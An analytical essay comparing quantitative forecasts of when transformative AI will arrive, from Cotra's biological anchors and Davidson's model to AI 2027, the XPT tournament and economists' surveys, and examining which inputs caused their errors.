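The most influential forecast of this kind in the early 2020s was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. It estimated when an AI developer would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so Cotra estimated the number from several comparisons with biology, called anchors. The main anchors started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another used the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of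 them were much too low.

The other half of the model forecasts how much computation developers will have. If growth is constant, the date follows from one division:

years = log₁₀(R/C) / log₁₀(s × p × a)

R is the computation required and C is the amount used in today's largest training run. The yearly growth factors are s for spending, p for computation per dollar and a for algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's own calculation is more elaborate because it covers every anchor and lets some trends slow down. According to the researcher Rose Hadshar, the best-guess settings gave about a 46% chance that developers could afford the computation by 2050, with a median of about 2053.

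### Most of the error was in one input

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Cotra's model and of a successor with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this comparison to work out what went wrong. Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close, so in 2020 she roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was in algorithmic progress: she expected about 1.3-fold a year, but it was about 3-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

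The gap between GPT-3 and a plausible requirement was about 12 orders of magnitude (OOM). The table shows how long crossing that gap would take at a constant rate, with some or all of the inputs corrected.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to cross 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.6-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
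| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

This is a simplification, and it gives 22 years rather than the 33 that Cotra's median implied. But correcting the input for algorithmic progress alone removes about eight and a half of the ten years of error.

The 3.6 figure may be a mistake, because Astral Codex Ten also gives it as the measured growth in physical computation. Crox has put the growth expected in the successor model at about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate 12 orders of magnitude would take 30 years. The forecast was much too slow on either figure.

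Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but nobody can yet train a transformative system or measure improvements in it. She warned that some readers would want to choose a faster rate instead.

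Using 1.7 unchanged would have cut the 22 years to 18, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for a little under half of the delay from this input and the study for the rest. By 2019, matching a 2012 model on image recognition was an easy target with few improvements left to find. Later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard targets.

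The strange-looking anchors affected the forecast date much less. At the forecast rate of growth, an error of one OOM in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, so matching the effect of the wrong growth rate would take an error of more than five OOM. The model also averaged the anchors, so the very high and very low ones offset each other. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. Nobody can yet say whether that anchor is right, because the requirement, unlike the rest of the model, can't be scored until transformative AI exists.

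For the same reason, it is too early to say that the date itself is wrong. The 2050s look implausible mainly when compared with other current forecasts. If transformative AI needs far more computation than the anchors suggest, two large errors could cancel out and leave Cotra's date about right.

### What the critics got right

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. On that assumption, computation keeps getting cheaper until developers can afford any amount of it. Measured growth in effective compute has not supported this objection. If computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, cheaper hardware accounts for only a sixth of that growth (on a log scale). Spending and better algorithms account for most of the rest.

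His better point, made almost in passing, was that a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them. He complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Her forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers, and it turned out to be the input that mattered most.

Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new technique to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no multiplier for "algorithmic progress" could represent. Astral Codex Ten argues that this hasn't happened so far, and treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a change in the trend of a measure that Cotra didn't use. That is debatable, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. But they run on the same kind of hardware and benefit from the same growth in computation, so they haven't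 made Cotra's inputs irrelevant.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments has held up better. He argued that if the current approach were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for a faster one and probably find it, so transformative AI should arrive before the date Cotra calculated. This argument is much easier to get right than a forecast because it implies only that Cotra's date is too late, without giving another date.

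Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra gave a wide distribution for the requirement but single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. In the simplified calculation, algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold a year gives 22, 18 and 13 years, so varying this input alone could have spread the date over nine years. With single values, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data.

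### The suspicion that the answer came first

One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have largely settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted some other input to keep the date respectable. The reader attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not to deception.

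If an author adjusted the inputs to match a date they had already guessed, the errors in those inputs would be correlated, because the author would change each input to make up for changes in the others. Studying the inputs individually could not reveal this. The computed date would have the same error as the author's direct guess, so agreement between the two would not be evidence for either.

Cotra's later revision somewhat supports the suspicion. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, following the general shift in opinion, and wrote that the change came mostly from thinking and talking with people, not from events. The reader counted about five changes to the model, none of them a straightforward increase in algorithmic progress, so the model had room for an earlier date. However, she made the revision before ChatGPT caused the largest shift in opinion.

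The blog replied that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the input that mattered. There was essentially one usable study, and even rounding its figure up would have given a date that was far too late. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices also count against the suspicion, because they matched later measurements better than numbers chosen to protect an answer probably would. But an author who wanted a particular date could get it more easily by changing the requirement, which nobody can check. The reader conceded that the hypothesis is worryingly hard to falsify.

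### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor that adds a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including AI research. That speeds up research, which increases effective compute further, and investors spend more once they see what AI can earn. Adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

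Crox started from a version of the model that put full automation of the economy in 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 when he reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes, and only one replaced forecasts with measurements.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Measured growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
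| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox arrived at 2030 as the mean of several scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035.

The lower requirement comes from Crox's assumption that the models of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Combining the two cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a reduction of nearly four orders of magnitude. Crox gives 1% to 10% as a reasonable range for the share of tasks and admits that the share is hard to ground in data.

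The measured inputs alone therefore move the date in Davidson's model five or six years earlier, from 2040 to the mid-2030s. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on a number that another forecaster could set differently. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, a few weeks from now.

### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

*AI 2027* is the best-known successor to these models. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story, written by Scott Alexander, in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. A separate model estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", defined as a system that does the job of an AI company's research engineers 30 times as fast and as cheaply.

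The simpler of the forecasting model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon. In early 2025 the best AI system could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and the forecasters assumed that this horizon would double in 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years of work, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Each gave about a 40% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially and a similar chance that it would grow faster, with every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The forecasting model then added a speed-up from AI's help with research.

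A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the faster curve implies. If the doubling time starts at T₀ and shrinks by a fraction α each time, n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, this approaches T₀/α, or 45 months with the forecasters' values, so the horizon reaches infinity after that time whatever it was at the start. The table shows the effect of the curve before the model adds any speed-up from AI research.

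| Required horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| A trillion years of work | 238 | just under 45 |

The disagreement between the two forecasters shifts the date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the faster curve. Their dates were therefore closer together than their views of the technology, partly because of a 10% figure that, according to titotal, the write-up did not justify. The original model also included no uncertainty in that figure. A reader who replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035 from the simulation.

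titotal grants that an equation can eventually break down and still be a good approximation for a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the curve by arguing that longer tasks add fewer new skills, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They agreed with several of the other criticisms, including that a graph they had shared did not represent the model, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland's revised version treated the 10% as uncertain.

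The data since then can't settle the dispute. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, the exponential curve gives 2.2 hours for April 2026 and the faster curve gives 2.9. METR's measurement for a model from that month was 3.1 hours, close to the faster curve. But an exponential curve that doubles every four months gives 2.8 hours, and METR changed its set of tasks between the two dates.

titotal's more general objection is that METR's trend had only 11 data points, while the full model had at least nine parameters. Two curves with three parameters each fitted the points about equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached a few months of work. titotal then drew six curves with a plausible story behind each, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. The second, more complicated method did not escape the problem. It displayed a curve fitted to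 scores on the benchmark RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by judgment, which differed a good deal from the curve's.

### Events against the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario itself contained many narrow forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by comparing how fast each quantity moved with its pace in the scenario. In February the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's.

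| Forecast | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company reaches a $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | about $65bn (Anthropic) |

Progress differed widely between measures, which a single figure for the pace doesn't show. The SWE-bench score had been 72% when the scenario appeared, so it rose by less than a fifth of the expected amount. Revenue grew faster than expected. By September 2026 it was 1.7 times the forecast on Todd's figure, and OpenAI's lower figure would also have beaten the forecast. Someone who judged the scenario by its revenue forecasts would have concluded that it was too cautious.

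The result also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 forecasts concerned computing, so the AI Futures Project averaged over categories to give those seven less weight. Averaging the individual forecasts instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time horizon was on schedule compared with a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in early 2027, but it advanced at two thirds of the pace shown in the mistaken graph.

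By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from its having dropped older forecasts from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The project called its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error. In the scenario, China's government consolidates its AI companies in mid-2026 and concentrates on acquiring chips. This does not seem to have happened.

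A scenario can run too fast even if its authors judge every step well. Suppose a step has a median duration of ten months and could easily take half or twice as long. If its possible durations follow a bell curve on a log scale, the most likely duration is only about six months. A story in which every step takes its most likely time will therefore usually finish too early. Lifland has said that *AI 2027* was written partly by choosing what seemed most likely at each point, so some of the lag may come from the scenario format.

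The pace gives another way to calculate a date. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the lag in the forecasts for 2025 will also apply to different kinds of events, but the mixed results so far give little reason to expect one constant factor.

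### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

At the end of 2025 the group replaced its original model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. The new model follows Cotra's and Davidson's design, and the group at first based its requirement for an Automated Coder on the time horizon alone. It later added two alternatives because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

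Their preferred alternative uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

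The date depends heavily on the first number, which is hard to measure. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 gives a date of 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives 2030. The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, but the first figure was a median among heavy users and the second was a geometric mean. Taken literally, they imply a doubling every two months. The forecasters chose a slower rate, partly because the second model was above the company's long-term trend.

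The other alternative uses revenue. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops an Automated Coder and calculate the level of ability that implies. They expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They acknowledge that revenue depends on things other than ability, such as how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

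All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident. He also noted that the 75% pace measured against *AI 2027* implied roughly the same period. But the methods share the model's forecasts of computing and algorithms, and the same few people chose the parameters for each. If computing grows more slowly than forecast, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results when choosing parameters, but concede they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's answer before setting his own uplift parameters.

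The forecasters' judgment has sometimes improved on their models. In April 2025 the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, similarly lowered the new model's chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by 2035.

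Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from about 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared to late 2029 at the end of that year, then back to mid-2028 in April 2026. Lifland's went from 2030 to early 2032 and back to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project, though the earliest figures are for a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. The dates moved slightly earlier in August, and again in November because of METR's report on Anthropic. Some of the initial shift to later dates came from correcting the model, so the changes reflect revisions to the method as well as news about AI.

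Since August, the forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which will make them harder to score. If 2030 passes without an Automated Coder, the forecasters could argue that regulation or a voluntary slowdown caused the delay, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether they are right.

### Ten steps multiplied together

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders also built an estimate from parts but arrived at almost the opposite answer. In 2023 they listed ten things that would have to happen for transformative AGI to exist by 2043. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of a human.

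| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
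| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of these ten probabilities is 0.4%. An error in any of them changes the estimated chance that the event happens at all, and leaving out an alternative route always makes that estimate too low. Cotra's model also multiplies, but it multiplies growth rates, so an error in one changes the estimated date when the threshold is crossed.

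Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that each probability assumes success in all the earlier steps, as it should, but their numbers may not reflect that assumption. If researchers had already invented an AGI that learns faster than humans and costs less than $25 an hour, companies would have an enormous incentive to build chips, power stations and robots, and very capable AGI workers to help design them. Under those conditions, probabilities of 46% and 60% look low.

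The last five steps together have a 38% chance of success, which makes sense if wars, pandemics and other disruptions have twenty years to occur. But in many of the worlds where the technical steps succeed, they succeed early, which leaves less time for disruptions. If the risk is the same every year and AGI arrives after seven years, the chance of avoiding all five disruptions is about 71%.

Suppose, for illustration, that inventing fast-learning algorithms would raise the probabilities of the later technical steps to 60% for cost, 85% for robots and 80% for chips and power. The result would rise from 0.4% to 3.7%, and using a combined 71% for the last five steps would bring it to about 7%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders underestimated these correlations, their result could therefore be too low by a factor of about 17.

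The demanding definition explains much less. The AI Futures Project's milestones don't require robots, but removing that step only raises the estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%. The 16% probability for cost matters more, because the product can't exceed 16% whatever the other probabilities are. It looks pessimistic given how fast the price of benchmark answers has been falling, though the price of finished work may be falling more slowly.

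Even if the other eight steps were certain, the first two would limit the probability to 24%, so correlations among those eight can't raise it further. Anyone who thinks this kind of AGI is more likely than that by 2043 has to disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about how soon researchers will find the algorithms.

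## The same people asked for the parts and for the whole

Cotra, the AI Futures Project, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders each chose their own inputs, so it is hard to tell how much their answers differ because of the method and how much because of the forecaster. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 allows a cleaner comparison, because its participants predicted how fast spending would grow and algorithms would improve, and also directly estimated how likely transformative AI (TAI) was. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, put the spending and algorithm forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, compared with the 3.75% they had estimated directly.

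### How the Direct Approach calculates a date

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* compares effective compute with an estimated requirement, as Cotra's model does, but bases the requirement on a scaling law instead of on comparisons with brains. It assumes that an AI could transform the economy if it wrote scientific papers that people couldn't tell from an expert's.

The scaling law gives a language model's loss as

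L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The excess, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives that a machine wrote the text. If the excess halves, a reader needs roughly twice as much text to tell that a machine wrote it. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff guessed that a transformative system would have to go undetected for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal reader.

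The requirement is very sensitive to these guesses. With Epoch AI's exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), making the excess loss ten times smaller takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) more compute. Epoch AI gives a range of about 10 to 290 for the multiplier of 53, and that range alone moves the requirement by more than nine OOM. Epoch AI calls the multiplier perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

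The XPT participants did not forecast the requirement, so Hadshar kept Epoch AI's version and changed only the inputs in the first three rows below.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold | 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60m (2023) | $35m (2024) | $60m (2024) |
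| Model's median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer, TAI by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |
| Direct answer, AGI by 2070 | – | 13% | 25% |

The direct answers come from a survey at the end of the tournament, which not everyone completed. When Hadshar used only people who completed the survey, the model gave 54% for superforecasters and 64% for experts, so the gap between the model's results and the direct answers doesn't come from comparing different people. However, only 14 to 19 experts answered each input question.

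### The inputs were too low

The superforecasters' figure of $35 million was probably out of date when they gave it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. An increase from that to Metaculus's figure of $178 million in October 2024 means costs grew about 80% a year. That rate is within Epoch AI's range and several times the top of either group's range.

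The participants' growth rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, so a long slowdown could still bring growth down to what they expected, but it would have to be severe. Spending would grow 15-fold over those 26 years at 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, but would grow that much in about nine years at 34%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

The participants forecast algorithmic progress only for image classification. Crox's broader figure of about threefold a year is above both groups' ranges but within Epoch AI's.

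Hadshar found that the two growth rates account for most of the change in the model's dates, and that the starting cost hardly matters. If computation gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, the midpoints of the ranges imply that effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year for superforecasters, 2.6-fold for experts and 6.5-fold for Epoch AI. Crox's comparison found 10.7-fold growth, so even Epoch AI's defaults were too slow. Epoch AI raised both growth rates in October 2023, and the model's median is now 2029, though Epoch AI says the model doesn't represent its staff's overall views.

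Correcting the participants' inputs would therefore move the model's answer even further from what they said directly.

### Why the two answers differ so much

Some of the direct answers were incoherent. The survey defined TAI as a year of world economic growth above 15%. Superforecasters gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and experts gave 16% and 10%, although the probability can't be lower for the later date. Answers about AGI also depended on the format of the question. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. But the inconsistencies about growth are only a few percentage points, so they can't account for a gap of about 50 points. In the main tournament, the experts who later took the survey had given 16.9% for 2100, which is consistent with their survey answer of 16% for 2070.

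A larger part of the gap comes from different definitions. Epoch AI defines TAI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. The survey question required the growth to happen. Regulation, slow adoption or energy shortages could prevent that growth without making Epoch AI's calculation wrong.

The survey's AGI question is a closer match because it covered cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or any comparably profound transformation. The median forecast for this by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. Using these answers instead of the TAI ones closes a little under half of the superforecasters' gap and about a third of the experts', measured on a log scale. If TAI requires AGI, the medians imply that superforecasters saw roughly a 30% chance of explosive growth given AGI, and experts about 65%.

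The rest probably comes from the requirement and the model's structure, neither of which the participants chose. Hadshar thinks they would have rejected the model's assumptions. Someone who doubts that larger language models will ever replace human workers can forecast spending perfectly and still give TAI a very low probability without contradicting themselves.

Differences over checkable inputs, such as spending and algorithms, explain little of the disagreement with Epoch AI's model. Replacing the model's default inputs with the superforecasters' lowers its probability of TAI by 2070 from 76% to 53%. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. In log-odds, changing the inputs closes less than a quarter of the gap between the model's default forecast and their direct answer. For experts, it closes about a fifth.

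The inputs also depend on what the participants believed about the requirement. A forecaster who believed that a large enough training run would produce TAI would expect companies to pay for one. The participants' low spending forecasts presumably reflect doubts that such a run would produce TAI, so combining those forecasts with Epoch AI's requirement mixes two incompatible views. The model would probably have given more than 53% if the participants had forecast spending on the assumption that the requirement was right.

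None of this shows that 53% is a better forecast than 3.75%. The participants underestimated AI on the questions that have resolved, which is some reason to raise their direct answers. But how far to raise them depends mainly on the requirement, which no outcome has tested so far.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* repeated the exercise with Cotra's model. The superforecasters' inputs moved its median from about 2050 to about 2090.

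### Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run view to trust?

If accurate short-run forecasters tended to agree about the long run, that would be a reason to favour their view. Once 38 XPT questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute correlated participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

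The test could easily have missed a real relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens the observed correlation. If only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which a test with this many participants would often miss.

The scores also combined AI with climate technology, where optimistic forecasts were wrong, so overall accuracy does little to show who was right about AI. The experts did better on the AI questions alone. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI specialists among them also tended to expect larger long-term effects, such as very high economic growth. The experts' better accuracy on AI is weak evidence for that long-run view, because it rests on four related questions.

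The comparison in the AI Digest survey covered only AI. Epoch AI divided the forecasters by when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and compared their scores on the five benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a difference that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

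Most of the people who expected HLMI later still expected it fairly soon. Half of all respondents expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the later group had dates in between. We can't tell from this result whether someone who expects HLMI in 2080 would have done as well.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight on the forecasters who do best. They cite the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, which identified people who consistently beat the baselines. But they call extending the method to long-horizon questions an open problem, and there is no sign of a solution yet in the XPT or AI Digest results. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, which will at least show whether forecasters who do well over two years also do well over eight.

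### What economists disagree about

Someone could be right about how capable AI will be in 2030 and still be badly wrong about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario.

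In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for annual growth to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress. The rapid scenario raised their forecast for the late 2040s to 3.5% and the AI professionals' forecast to 5.3%. The XPT superforecasters' answers look less strange beside these numbers, since many well-informed people can imagine AI that does nearly everything without expecting growth anywhere near 15%.

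Karger and colleagues then divided the variance in the forecasts into four parts. These are the economists' results for growth to 2030:

| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
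| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement was about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham had instead concluded that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The bottom two rows also show that a perfect forecast of AI progress would help little. By these figures, learning which scenario will happen would remove only 5.2% of the variance and reduce the typical error in the growth forecast from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46.

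This result depends heavily on who answered. Three quarters of the economists gave the rapid scenario at least a 6.7% chance, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points, so disagreement about AI progress can't matter much. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, the same increase in probability raises expected growth by about 3.7 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect advanced AI to transform the economy, even if Karger and colleagues are right about economists in general.

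The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario: a quarter gave it a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Separating the two scenarios would attribute roughly a tenth of the disagreement to AI progress, according to a rough estimate from the published medians and quartiles. That is much more than the table suggests but still a small share.

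Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could picture different machines under the same label, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey. But a later comparison supports the main finding. LEAP's panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026, and their economic forecasts were hardly different.

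### A pilot on the speed of AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

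The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. A high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day or less, would have changed few participants' forecasts, because many already expected AI to exceed human performance on it by 2027.

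The superforecasters and experts agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median superforecaster gave each a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each one above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought such an acceleration would imply AGI. The superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

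There were 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could move these medians a long way. The acceleration question will resolve soon, because the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.

### What a benchmark score can't settle

A benchmark result helps to decide between two views of AGI only if the people who hold them expect different scores. Suppose people who expect AGI early forecast a score of 45% and people who expect it late forecast 40%, both with a standard deviation of 15 points. The result will typically favour the group that is right by a ratio of about 1.06 to 1. Ten independent questions like this would typically favour that group by only 1.7 to 1, and benchmark questions are seldom independent.

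In the AI Digest survey, people with early dates for HLMI tended to forecast higher scores. But Epoch AI points out that people can forecast a late date without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they think we can learn from benchmarks about progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, has tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas a real AI project can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A model could exceed human scores on the benchmark and still be unable to run such a project.

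The survey's intervals also suggest that benchmarks are easier to forecast than effects on the world. People could give an 80% interval with each answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the right share. The figure was 73% for public concern about technology and only 58% for the AI companies' revenue, which these forecasters were too confident about. Seven outcomes are too few to establish a general rule, especially since everyone's intervals on a question are tested against the same outcome.

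Measurements closer to the outcome in dispute may do more to reduce disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. After respondents learned the results, the range of their forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may explain only part of the change.
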